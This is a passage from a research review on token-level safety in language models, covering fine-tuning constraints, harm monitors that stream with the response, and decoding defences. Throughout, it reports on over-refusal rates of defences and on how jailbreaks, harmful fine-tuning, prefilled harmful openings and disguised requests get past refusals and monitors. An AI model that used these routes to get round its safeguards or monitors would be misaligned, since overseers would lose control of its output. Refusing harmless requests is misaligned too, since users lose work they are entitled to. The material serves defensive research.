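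2. Rearranging gives V(w) = β log[P*(w)/P_aligned(w)] + β log Z.
3. Assume that the customer's token y beats the aligned model's average choice with probability σ(V(y) − average V). The log Z terms cancel, which leaves σ(β log[P*(y)/P_aligned(y)] + β KL(P_aligned‖P*)).
4. The KL term is never negative, so dropping it can only increase the negative logarithm. Putting the model being trained in place of P* and multiplying by 2/β gives the loss.

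The gradient shows more directly what the loss does. Each token contributes its ordinary gradient multiplied by a weight:

weight = 2 / (1 + r^β)

At the start of fine-tuning r is 1, so every weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As a token becomes more likely than it was in the aligned model, its weight falls, and with a large β it falls very quickly.

| Position | β | Weight when the token is 10 times as likely | Weight when it is 1,000 times as likely |
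|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Tokens 2 to 5 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.000002 |
| Later tokens | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

If the aligned model opens with "Sure" 0.01% of the time, fine-tuning has to make that word 1,000 times as likely to raise the rate to 10%. At that rate, the push towards "Sure" is only 6% as strong as in ordinary training.

With this constraint, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses 4.6% of the time after fine-tuning on harmful answers, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. For Gemma-7B-1.1-IT, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama model with the same β at every token position. The last column below gives its accuracy on school maths problems after fine-tuning on such problems. Its accuracy beforehand was 25.5%.

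| Constraint | Harmful responses after training on harmful answers | Harmful responses after training to obey | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 79.5% | 41.7% |
| Tight on the first five tokens, 0.1 afterwards | 4.6% | 8.1% | 37.4% |
| β = 0.1 everywhere | 86.2% | 41.6% | 39.4% |
| β = 0.5 everywhere | 7.2% | 17.1% | 34.8% |
| β = 2 everywhere | 0.5% | 3.4% | 2.1% |

The second and third rows differ only in how they treat the first five tokens, yet the harmful-response rate after training on harmful answers is 4.6% in one and 86.2% in the other. This gap is some of the strongest causal evidence that fine-tuning removes refusals by changing the opening of the response.

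The result also depends on a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises over the first ten updates. Without it, the constrained model reached 29.1% after training on harmful answers and 69.6% after training to obey. Every weight starts at 1, so the first few updates are nearly unconstrained, and a few unconstrained updates are enough to stop the model from refusing.

When the fine-tuning data is harmless, the warm-up may matter more than the constraint. Fine-tuning on conversation summaries raised the harmful-response rate to 23.4% with ordinary training and 23.1% with the constraint alone. The rate was 3.8% with the warm-up alone and 3.2% with both. On a dataset of database queries, either one was enough to keep the rate low.

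### Choosing words instead of positions

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, protect particular words wherever they occur in a response. Their method, PACT, starts with an aligned model's responses to harmful prompts. At each position, it compares the probabilities that the aligned and base models give to every token v in the vocabulary. The token's score is the average difference:

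d(v) = average of [P_aligned(v) − P_base(v)]

PACT keeps the 50 tokens with the highest scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include "I", "cannot" and "assistant", but also "or", "provide" and the comma. A high score means alignment made a token more common in these responses. Like a peak in KL divergence, it doesn't show that the token affects the outcome.

To test the words' influence, Wang and colleagues raised the scores of all 50 words at every step, which multiplied each word's odds relative to any token outside the 50 by about 148. The share of harmful responses fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting random tokens had no such effect. But the test used only harmful prompts, and a model made so much more likely to produce "I" and "cannot" would probably refuse many harmless requests too.

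Banning the 50 tokens raised the harmful-response rate only from 33.5% to 41.5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety relies on a limited set of tokens, but the model still avoided a harmful response 58.5% of the time without using any of them. The starting rate also suggests that they tested the base model, since the aligned one scored 3% on the same benchmark.

During fine-tuning, PACT adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

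L = ordinary loss + 3 × average of KL(Q_aligned ‖ Q_new)

Q_aligned is the aligned model's distribution over the 50 tokens, with each probability multiplied by the token's score and the results rescaled to sum to 1. Q_new is the distribution over the same tokens in the model being trained. If Q_new also sums to 1, the penalty depends only on the relative probabilities of the 50 tokens. Fine-tuning could then move most of the probability from "I" to "Sure" without increasing the penalty, as long as those relative probabilities stayed the same.

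Harmful training examples create another problem. Partway through a harmful answer, the aligned model often predicts more harmful text, so it is a poor guide to safe behaviour. PACT therefore mixes in predictions that the aligned model makes from the response so far without seeing the request. The share of these predictions depends on how widely each model spreads its probability over the 50 tokens, and it stays between about 27% and 73% early in the response.

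Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples, 500 of them harmful, and compared PACT with the loss from 2024. The table shows harmful-response rates on the HarmBench benchmark.

| Model and task | Ordinary training | Constraint on opening tokens | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 95.0% | 45.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 87.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
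| Gemma-2-9B, maths | 86.0% | 42.5% | 14.5% |

In all four cases, task accuracy with PACT was either higher than with ordinary training or within a point of it. The older constraint did far worse in the newer study than in Qi and colleagues' tests. The newer study used different models, more harmful data and a different judge, and its description of the training doesn't mention the warm-up that the older method needed.

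In another experiment, Wang and colleagues added PACT's components one at a time while fine-tuning on news topics.

| Version | Harmful responses, HarmBench | Harmful responses, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the whole vocabulary | 73.0% | 36.7% |
| Penalty on the 50 tokens only | 69.0% | 25.9% |
| With tokens weighted by score | 51.5% | 18.9% |
| With predictions made without the request | 10.5% | 6.7% |
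| With those predictions fading out later in the response | 13.5% | 5.8% |

Restricting the penalty to 50 tokens helped a little on HarmBench and more on StrongREJECT. On HarmBench, the largest improvement by far came from the predictions made without the request. No version combined those predictions with a penalty on the whole vocabulary, so selecting tokens may not be necessary.

### Preference training on selected tokens

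Other researchers select tokens to improve general performance. Microsoft's researchers used Pivotal Token Search to make preference pairs for training Phi-4. Each pair contains two tokens that could follow the same text, one that raises the chance of a correct answer and one that lowers it. Training on complete solutions can reinforce the wrong token. For example, training on GPT-4o's successful solution would strongly reinforce the token that put the answer at risk, because that token was so unlikely.

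Single tokens also make the comparison simple. When tokens a and b follow the same text, the sum in the softmax formula cancels:

log p(a) − log p(b) = u(a) − u(b)

Training therefore acts directly on the difference between the two raw scores.

| Benchmark | Before preference training | Pivotal pairs only | Complete-response pairs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
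| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| ArenaHard (judged by a GPT-4 model) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |

The pivotal pairs were more useful for maths, and the complete responses were more useful on ArenaHard. But the number of tokens per pair wasn't the only difference between the datasets. The pivotal dataset had about 250,000 pairs, while the complete-response dataset had about 850,000 and used GPT-4o as a judge. The results also provide little evidence about refusals, because only 3,000 examples in the pivotal dataset concerned safety or questions that the model couldn't answer.

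*ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses less compute by selecting tokens based on probabilities that the model already computes during training. It modifies SimPO, which trains a model to give preferred responses a higher average log probability per token than rejected ones. ConfPO averages only over tokens whose probability is at or below the mean for their response, so it selects by surprisal rather than entropy. It selects about 40% of tokens at the start of training and 45% to 49% at the end.

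On AlpacaEval 2, a base Mistral model had a length-adjusted win rate of 28.9% when trained with ConfPO and 27.1% with SimPO. For a base Llama-3 model, the rates were 28.3% and 27.0%. The gain was only 0.3 points for a Llama-3 model that was already aligned. Selecting the same share of tokens at random lowered the two base models' win rates to 23.3% and 24.0%, so the choice of tokens matters.

Some of ConfPO's advantage over SimPO may come from tuning. Yoon and colleagues used the SimPO paper's settings for SimPO but different ones for ConfPO. Averaging over surprising tokens also makes the log probabilities larger in magnitude, which strengthens the training signal much as a change of settings would.

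These benchmarks measure how well a model follows instructions, and the same rule could work differently for refusals. If a preferred refusal opens with "I" at a probability of 0.95, ConfPO would normally leave that word out of the training loss. It would still include an unlikely "Sure" at the start of the rejected response, so training would make the harmful opening less likely without directly raising the probability of the safe one.

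*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trains on every position instead. It treats each token of the preferred response as better than the token at the same position in the rejected one. But once the responses diverge, the two tokens follow different text, and one text may already be much better than the other. One version of the method corrects for this by comparing the expected value of continuing each text. If the preferred response already has the better start, its next token gets less credit. Phi-4's pairs don't need this correction because both tokens follow the same text.

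Nguyen and colleagues report that their method outperforms several existing ones, including on tests of helpfulness and harmlessness. Assigning credit to individual tokens therefore doesn't require discarding most of them.

### Making the model write down its decision

*ShallowDefend* creates a decisive token and trains the model to choose it well. Before each reply, the model writes an assessment of what the user wants and then a decision, either COMPLY or REFUSE. The method is designed for attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages.

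They trained the model by reinforcement learning on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations. They knew which conversations were harmful, so a simple rule could give a reward of 1 if the model's last decision was correct and a reply followed it. If no reply had been required, the model could have earned the full reward on harmful conversations by writing REFUSE and stopping. In another version, a judge model scored the reply, and the model being trained could also choose to redirect the user to something safe.

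For each conversation, the training method sampled 16 responses and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If the decision was the same in all 16, this rule produced no training signal, which fits Young's theory.

The table compares both versions with the strongest rival method for each model. The researchers trained the rivals on the same data. XSTest and XSB measure over-refusal.

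| Model | Method | Harmful-response rate | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 40.1% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| | X-Boundary | 13.7% | 16.8% | 50.3% |
| | Reward for correct decision | 9.6% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| | Reward from judge | 7.1% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 53.9% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| | MUSE-D | 14.3% | 20.4% | 40.9% |
| | Reward for correct decision | 6.6% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
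| | Reward from judge | 12.4% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

The Llama model trained with the judge's reward gave about half as many harmful responses as X-Boundary while refusing about as many harmless XSB requests, which looks like a real improvement. The Qwen3 results are less impressive. The version with the fewest harmful responses refused more than half of the harmless XSB requests, up from 15.6% before training, and the other version performed much like MUSE-D.

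The written decision accounts for much of the safety gain. When the researchers removed the decision line but kept the assessment, safety fell on every test, and against human attackers it fell below the undefended model's. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less.

But training also changed the reply that follows the decision. When the researchers replaced the text before the reply with a version that ended in COMPLY, the untrained models became much less safe, while the trained ones stayed far safer. The Llama model trained to make correct decisions was about as safe as when it wrote the decision itself. So the decision line was no longer very pivotal in that model, at least when it was changed from REFUSE to COMPLY.

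An attacker could also leave the refusal in place and insert text after it. The researchers tested this by forcing the decision REFUSE and then adding the first few tokens of a harmful reply. This removed most of the untrained models' safety. Training protected the Llama model considerably, though less as the inserted text got longer, and it protected Qwen3 very little. Writing a decision first therefore moves the vulnerable point later in the response but doesn't fully remove it.

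### Six defences and their cost

Ri and colleagues tested six training defences for reasoning models and found that most reduced one error rate by increasing the other. Four train on example thinking traces. ThinkSafe has the model write its own traces while researchers steer it towards refusal, and SafeKey emphasises a key sentence about safety. R1-ACT adds an explicit assessment of harm, and STAR-1 uses about 1,000 examples based on written policies. RAPO and STAIR also use preferences or rewards.

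To judge such a trade, one can compare it with a defence that ignores the request. Suppose a developer left Qwen3-8B unchanged but replaced a random share f of its answers with refusals. To lower its harmful-response rate from 86.9% to ThinkSafe's 30.9%, f would have to be about 64%:

86.9% × (1 − f) = 30.9%

Over-refusal would then rise from 6.0% to

6.0% + f × 94.0% = 66.6%

The last column of the table gives this figure for each defence.

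| Defence on Qwen3-8B | Harmful-response rate | Over-refusal rate | Over-refusal with random refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 6.0% | — |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 66.6% |
| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 62.5% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 55.6% |
| STAIR | 53.8% | 45.3% | 41.8% |
| SafeKey | 56.3% | 28.0% | 39.1% |
| R1-ACT | 57.0% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

ThinkSafe and RAPO do clearly better than refusing at random, so they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones to some extent. R1-ACT does hardly better than random, and STAIR does worse. Because the prompts were unusually difficult, all four methods might do better on ordinary requests.

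The same method can also have opposite effects on different models. In GPT-OSS-20B, STAR-1 cut over-refusal from 44.9% to 14.8% but raised the harmful-response rate from 26.5% to 71.7%. STAIR barely changed that model's harmful-response rate but raised over-refusal to 68.6%.

R1-ACT's assessment step resembles the one in *ShallowDefend*, but R1-ACT increased over-refusal in all four models. Evidently, asking a model to write an assessment isn't enough to make it judge requests well. *ShallowDefend* also rewarded correct decisions on harmless conversations, but its over-refusal rates still rose, which suggests that these rewards only partly solve the problem.

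### Selected tokens or all of them?

Leaving tokens out of the loss saves little computation, because the model still has to process them as context for the tokens that remain. So selecting tokens is worthwhile only if it produces a better model. Finding the tokens can also take a lot of computation. ConfPO adds almost none, but PACT runs the aligned model twice on every example, and Pivotal Token Search has to generate many continuations. Microsoft's researchers didn't test whether using the same computation on complete responses to the same questions would have worked as well.

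Outside safety, some evidence supports training on selected tokens. In larger Qwen models, training on the most uncertain fifth of tokens worked better than training on all of them, and ConfPO had a smaller advantage. Both methods mostly discard tokens the model already predicts confidently, so their results don't show that only a handful of tokens are worth training on.

Qi and colleagues' comparison of constraints is clearer evidence for targeting selected tokens when the goal is to preserve refusals. Their constraint on the first five tokens led to fewer harmful responses and higher maths accuracy than applying β = 0.5 to every token. A higher uniform β would probably reduce accuracy further, and a lower one would make the model less safe, so no uniform setting is likely to do as well on both. However, Qi and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal.

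*ShallowDefend* provides the closest comparison for learning new safety behaviour. Using the same data and reward, the researchers trained the Llama model either on everything it wrote in its last turn or only on the tokens before the reply. Training on the earlier tokens alone made the model more robust to attack without changing the quality of its answers, but it also moderately increased over-refusal. Selecting tokens again improved one error rate and worsened the other.

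## Monitoring a response while it is written

Training makes harmful responses rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Many services show users each word as the model writes it, so a user may have read a harmful response before a conventional filter has checked the complete text. A streaming monitor checks the response as it is written and can stop it partway. If a few tokens always determined whether a response was safe, the monitor would only need to check those.

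### Likely, visible, certain

Harm can become likely long before it appears in the text, and a monitor may need still more text before it can be confident. In this invented example, a model answers a dangerous request:

| Token | Text | Chance of a harmful ending | Monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Sure" | 80% | 60% |
| 2–60 | Harmless background | 80% | 60–70% |
| 61 | The first usable instruction begins | 100% | 72% |
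| 75 | The instruction continues | 100% | 95% |

Harm becomes likely at token 1 and visible at token 61, but the monitor's estimate of the probability of harm doesn't reach 95% until token 75. By then the user has seen 14 tokens of instructions. A better monitor could eliminate that delay. But if the operator wants at least 95% of stops to be correct, even a perfect monitor couldn't stop the response at token 1, because one in five responses that begin this way end harmlessly.

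*ADTGuard* (2026) demonstrates a similar delay in a real response that offered ten harmful suggestions in reassuring language. The monitor's risk score first passed 0.5 at token 105 of 236, after the user had received four of the suggestions. Token 105 was a formatting mark, so the position of an alarm is poor evidence of where the harm began or which token caused it.

### The first five tokens

The simplest monitors read only the opening. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, introduced a method called temporal logit observability, which compares the model's raw scores for two lists of words. One list contains signs of compliance, such as "Sure" and "Certainly", and the other contains signs of refusal, such as "Sorry" and "I cannot". At each step t, the method averages the ten highest scores from each list and takes the difference:

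S(t) = average compliance score − average refusal score

A negative S(t) means that refusal words score higher. If S(t) is negative at none of the first five tokens, the early-stop rule halts the response and replaces it with a standard refusal.

Park and colleagues tested the rule on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 60 harmful requests and three kinds of attack. The rule cut the harmful-response rate from 39.6% to 13.1%, but the effect depended heavily on the attack. The table shows their results averaged over the four models.

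| Attack | Harmful responses without the rule | Harmful responses with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template around the request | 57.9% | 3.3% |
| Optimised string added to the request | 43.8% | 18.8% |
| Conversation over several messages | 17.1% | 17.1% |

The rule stopped none of the 41 harmful responses in the last row. In all of them, refusal words were ahead at some point in the first five tokens.

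The rule raised no false alarms on plain harmless requests. But when the researchers put harmless requests into the same formats as the attacks, it halted the responses to 46.0% of them, compared with 67% for successful attacks, so much of what it detects must be the format. A stricter version, which also requires a suspicious value of S before the first token, halted the responses to 12.6% of the harmless requests in attack format but to only 43% of the successful attacks.

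The time at which S first turned negative predicted attack success with an AUROC of 0.784 over all the data. The average within the 12 combinations of model and attack was 0.679, so some of the overall figure comes from differences between models and attacks. A search for refusal keywords scored slightly higher than this average, at 0.702. The method based on S also needs scores for words the model is unlikely to write, but many commercial services give scores for only the top 20 or so words, which include only 2% to 3% of the refusal list.

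### Surprise in the first ten tokens

Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, read ten tokens and look for uncertainty instead of particular words. They reason that safety training makes a model confident when it refuses, while a successful attack pushes it into unfamiliar text. Their score is

score = Σ rᵢ × [−log p(token i)]

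The weight rᵢ reflects how much the meaning of the sentence changes without token i, and the weights add up to 1. The resulting measure is a weighted average of surprisal, although the paper calls it entropy.

The monitor raises an alarm if a response's score exceeds the 75th percentile of scores for harmless prompts, so by design about a quarter of harmless prompts trigger one. On Llama-3-8B, it detected all 50 successful attacks. Of its alarms, 72% were correct, which implies about 19 false alarms among the 100 other prompts. It detected 77% of attacks on Mistral-7B and 33% on Vicuna-13B, a model with weaker safety training. On Falcon3-7B, responses to attacks scored lower than responses to harmless prompts, although none of those attacks succeeded.

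A third of the test prompts were attacks. If instead one request in 1,000 were an attack and a quarter of harmless requests set off an alarm, only about one alarm in 250 would be correct, even if the monitor never missed an attack. The attacks on most models also shared one elaborate template, with only the request changed. The monitor may have detected the strange style that the template produced. Testing harmless requests in the same template would have been a useful control.

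*CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) points out that comparing surprisal with entropy doesn't help when a model samples its tokens at random, because the two are equal on average no matter how badly the response is going.

### Repeated checks

One way to use entropy throughout a response would be to run a harm check at every high-entropy token. In the Qwen3-8B reasoning data, a fifth of tokens had high entropy, so a 500-token response would get about 100 checks. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the share of harmless responses with at least one false alarm is

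1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If one response in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor catches every harmful response but also flags 63% of harmless ones, it will raise about 630 false alarms for each correct one. Flagging only 1% of harmless responses would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per check. In practice, checks on nearby tokens tend to give the same result, which usually brings the share of harmless responses flagged below 63%, but the rate for a single check is still a poor estimate of the rate for a whole response.

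The monitor in *TRACE* (2026) builds this kind of accumulation into its score. It estimates a risk q at each token and combines the estimates:

R(t) = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_t)

R can never fall. If q is 1% per token, R reaches 63% after 100 tokens. R stays below 50% over a harmless 1,000-token response only if q averages less than about 0.07%.

Another approach is to fix the total error in advance and divide it among the checks. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) does this to decide when a model has enough information to stop. Segment j of the response gets an error budget of 6δ/(π²j²), and these budgets never add up to more than δ, however long the response is. With δ at 1%, the first segment gets 0.6% and the tenth only 0.006%. A harm monitor built the same way would become much less sensitive later in the response.

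De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, set the threshold on complete responses, so that no more than a chosen share of normal ones triggers any alarm. They studied responses that fall into endless repetition rather than harmful content. With that share set at 5%, none of their six simple monitors, including ones based on recent entropy and surprisal, gave advance warning much more often than random alarms did.

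### Probes that read one position

A probe can detect information that the word scores don't show, but it may still read the wrong position. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested probes that read the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the response begins. Like the probe on the first thinking token, each makes one prediction from one position.

| Prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
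|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests inside other text | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts (false alarms) | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The probes missed many more requests when other text surrounded them. In the missed cases where Doda could locate the original request inside the prompt, the same probe gave a high score at that request, but the score had dropped by the last token.

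Taking the highest score from anywhere in the prompt caught every disguised request, but it also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt. Doda then modelled the whole sequence of activations, using one statistical model of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. The new score is the average log-likelihood ratio per token:

score = (1/T) × [log P(sequence | harmful) − log P(sequence | harmless)]

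The sequence model, which used the same training data as the original probes, detected 97% to 98% of the disguised requests, with false alarms on 6% to 15% of XSTest prompts. Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool, not a finished defence. The harmless prompts had no similar surrounding text, so the sequence model may partly be detecting the disguise, as the early-stop rule seems to do.

### Monitors that score every token

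*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) presents the Streaming Content Monitor, which reads the request and gives every token of the response a harm score. It stops the response once k tokens have scored above a threshold. To train it, the researchers had a language model label the sentences in 29,000 responses, then marked the nouns, verbs and other content words in harmful sentences as harmful.

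The three versions of the monitor had macro F1 scores between 95.6% and 97.9%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful responses caught, and macro F1 averages it over the harmful and harmless classes. The largest version caught 97.2% of harmful responses and wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless ones. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased the share of correct alarms from about 84% to 98% but reduced the share of harmful responses caught from about 99% to 91%.

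On average, the monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens, but it has to check every token of a harmless response. Harmful words are spread roughly evenly through the responses in this dataset, so users would typically have seen nearly a fifth of the harmful words before the monitor stopped the response.

The dataset may also make the task easier than it looks. Only 160 of the 12,837 harmful responses were to harmless requests. A monitor that stopped every response to a harmful request would therefore catch 98.8% of harmful responses, though it would also wrongly stop 37.5% of harmless ones. Many of those harmless responses are probably refusals that are easy to recognise from their first words. Much of the high score could therefore come from the request and the opening of the response.

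*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the largest version on three other datasets. That version's F1 for harmful responses was between 59.8% and 83.4%, compared with 97.2% on its own test data.

Monitors can also check less often. *SentGuard* (2026) checks whole sentences. It caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two sentences and raised false alarms on 7.4% of safe ones.

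*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a monitor that scores every token using activations the model has already computed. It adds less than 0.5% overhead to serving the model, so reducing overhead is a weak reason to read only a few tokens.

### Where does the harm begin?

A monitor needs training examples that mark the right moment to raise an alarm. Fang and colleagues asked people to mark the first unsafe token in each of 300 responses. The Streaming Content Monitor and Qwen3Guard-Stream, a monitor from Alibaba, tended to raise alarms before that token. Fang and colleagues attribute the early alarms to oversensitivity to keywords.

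Early alarms have another possible explanation, at least for Qwen3Guard-Stream, which labels each token safe, unsafe or controversial. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the developers made its training labels by resampling continuations to find the earliest point from which most were unsafe, then having a language model check the result. These labels are meant to mark where harm becomes likely, whereas Fang and colleagues' volunteers marked where it becomes visible. All 300 responses did turn harmful, so an early alarm could have been a correct forecast. But "most" can mean 51%, so a monitor that applied this rule perfectly would still stop some responses that would have ended safely.

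Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) designed HaloGuard 2.0 to detect the visible onset, which they define as the first character of the earliest passage that makes a response unsafe. They label every token before it safe and every later one unsafe, and give extra weight to tokens within 16 positions of the change. The finished monitor raises an alarm if one token's estimated probability of harm reaches 97.5%, or if two tokens in a row reach 70%.

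The first version of the researchers' monitor had learned to classify the request instead of the response. In its training data, 98% of unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so it had few examples of a response turning harmful later. The researchers tested it on 332 pairs of responses to the same request, where one response turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. It flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one. On the harmful responses, the median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harmful content began.

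Lenin and colleagues then trained a copy on 106,043 responses designed to correct this. The set included safe and unsafe answers to the same requests, and about half of the unsafe answers began harmlessly. The researchers averaged the weights of the two models to make the released version. On six benchmarks with 12,347 responses in total, the released version caught 80.5% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 14.3% of harmless ones, compared with 69.8% and 23.0% for the first version.

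Averaging the two models lost some of the improvement in timing. In an earlier round of development, the corrected model alone detected 72.6% of onsets, compared with 47.6% for the averaged model, but the averaged model had a higher macro F1 (81.0%, compared with 76.3%). The benchmarks count a correct verdict on a response no matter when it comes, so they favour the averaged model even though it is worse at detecting when a response turns harmful.

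### How soon a monitor can be sure

De Negri and colleagues show that probes with similarly high scores of this kind can differ widely in how many tokens they flag before a failure begins. For one model, probes at every layer separated repetitive responses from normal ones with an AUROC above 0.96. But in the 256 tokens before the repetition began, the best layer's probe flagged seven times as many tokens as the worst layer's. When the false-alarm rate was limited to 5%, the probes' median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition in two models, but after it had begun in the third.

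When there is no advance warning, a monitor has to gather evidence after the onset. In the classical theory of change detection, if a monitor may raise one false alarm every A tokens on average, the delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln(A) / D

D is the KL divergence, in natural-log units, of the monitor's readings after the onset from those before it. With D = 0.4 and A = 100, the delay is about 12 tokens. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer doubles the delay to about 23 tokens.

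*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measured such delays for invented facts. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the theoretical minimum was about 1.3 tokens. A linear probe took 31 tokens, and a learned detector that accumulates evidence took 11 to 13, counting only the onsets it caught. Most of the improvement came from better scoring of individual tokens, since a more flexible probe that scored each token separately cut the delay to 18.

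A service can compensate for a short delay in detection by holding back the newest tokens until the monitor has processed more of the response. Lenin and colleagues recommend this for the most severe kinds of harm. At 50 tokens per second, holding back 20 tokens makes the user wait an extra 0.4 seconds.

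## Changing a few tokens during generation

When a response looks dangerous, software can change a few of its tokens and let the model continue instead of stopping the response. This method doesn't change the model's weights, so an operator can turn it on or off for each request. If a few tokens determine whether a response is safe, the method should also do little damage to ordinary answers.

*SafeDecoding* (2024) describes an early method of this kind, which uses a copy of the model fine-tuned to refuse more reliably. For the first two tokens, the algorithm considers only candidates that both the original model and the copy rank highly, and reweights them using the two models' probabilities. The original model then generates the rest of the response without the copy.

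The method worked against some attacks but not others. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *One Trigger Token Is Enough*, tested it on Vicuna-7B, a model with weak safety training. It cut the success rate from 98% to 4% for an attack that adds an optimised string to the request, but only from 100% to 98% for ReNeLLM, which hides the request inside a task such as completing a story. On Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, SafeDecoding often ended the response before writing any text.

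### Forcing a single token

Gu and colleagues, who had found that Llama-2's refusals all begin with "I", designed a simpler method called D-STT:

1. Give the aligned model 36 harmful requests and collect two refusals of each, using GPT-4 to check that they are refusals.
2. Record the first token of each of the 72 refusals, and the share of refusals that begin with it.
3. For every new request, draw the first token of the response from this list, in proportion to those shares.
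4. Let the model write the rest as usual.

D-STT does this for all requests, including harmless ones, and its choice of token doesn't depend on the request. The table averages the results over eight kinds of attack. An attack counts as successful if the response contains none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. GPT-4 also scored each response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful).

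| Model | Attack success, before and after | Harm score, before and after | Harmless XSTest prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 11.0%, 1.0% | 1.4, 1.0 | 41.2%, 42.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 78.5%, 8.0% | 3.9, 1.2 | 34.0%, 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8%, 15.0% | 2.9, 1.6 | 2.0%, 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40.3%, 16.8% | 2.4, 1.7 | 12.0%, 20.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5%, 16.5% | 2.0, 1.7 | 9.2%, 11.6% |

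The benefit is smaller on the three newer models, and measuring it with the phrase list makes it look larger than it is. An attack called AutoDAN succeeded only 20% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B with D-STT, but the average harm score was 2.74. Even if every successful attack scored 5, the other 80% of responses would still average about 2.2, so some responses must have contained both a refusal phrase and harmful content.

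On ordinary instructions, D-STT lowered the average quality score from 4.11 to 4.05 out of 5 for Llama-2 and from 4.03 to 3.91 for Vicuna. SafeDecoding lowered the two averages to 3.56 and 3.66. Vicuna's score for helpfulness alone fell further with D-STT, from 4.21 to 3.80. D-STT added 2% to the time per token on Llama-2 and 6% on Vicuna, compared with 6% and 15% for SafeDecoding.

### Why "I" is not yet a refusal

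Asked how to wrap a present, Llama-2 with D-STT began "I'm glad you asked!" and gave instructions. Many helpful answers can start with "I", so the model still has a choice after writing it. With random sampling, Bayes' rule gives the effect of the forced token:

odds of refusal after "I" = odds before × P("I" | refusal) / P("I" | helpful answer)

Suppose 95% of refusals and 10% of helpful answers begin with "I". Starting a response with "I" then multiplies the odds of refusal by 9.5. This raises a 1% chance of refusal to 9%, and a 20% chance to 70%, so the model still answers most plainly harmless requests but refuses most borderline ones.

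If the factor were the same for every request, D-STT would only make the model more cautious, not better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But the factor can differ. Many attacks push the model to open with something like "Sure", so helpful answers to them rarely begin with "I". If only 1% did, the factor would be 95, and a 10% chance of refusal would become 91%.

Longer forced openings restrict the response more. On Llama-2, forcing one token reduced the quality score by about 1.5%, two by 11%, and four by 23.5%. The second token didn't lower the harm score, and four tokens lowered it by only about 3%.

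Gu and colleagues also ran a control in which every response began with "Hi". Against PAIR, an attack that uses another model to rewrite the request, "Hi" cut the success rate on Vicuna from 88% to 46%, while the refusal token cut it to 6%. Roughly half of the reduction therefore came from replacing the opening the attack was designed to produce. On Llama-2, "Hi" left the success rate at 18%, and the refusal token reduced it to zero.

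The paper acknowledges that D-STT depends on safety alignment being shallow. An attack that made a response turn harmful halfway through could get around D-STT.

### Averaging risk over many tokens

Tan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, argue against basing a refusal on any single token. In their example, a user asks how to kill a process in Linux, and a safety check that looks at one token at a time objects to "kill". Their method, SEAT, writes four versions of the response in parallel. A small reward model gives each likely next token v a safety score s(v) between 0 and 1, and the risk at step t is

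U(t) = Σ p(v) × [1 − s(v)]

SEAT then smooths this risk over the response:

R(t) = 0.8 × R(t−1) + 0.2 × U(t)

Differences in entropy between harmful and harmless requests helped to motivate the design, but entropy doesn't appear in the rule. SEAT turns R into a safety score for each version:

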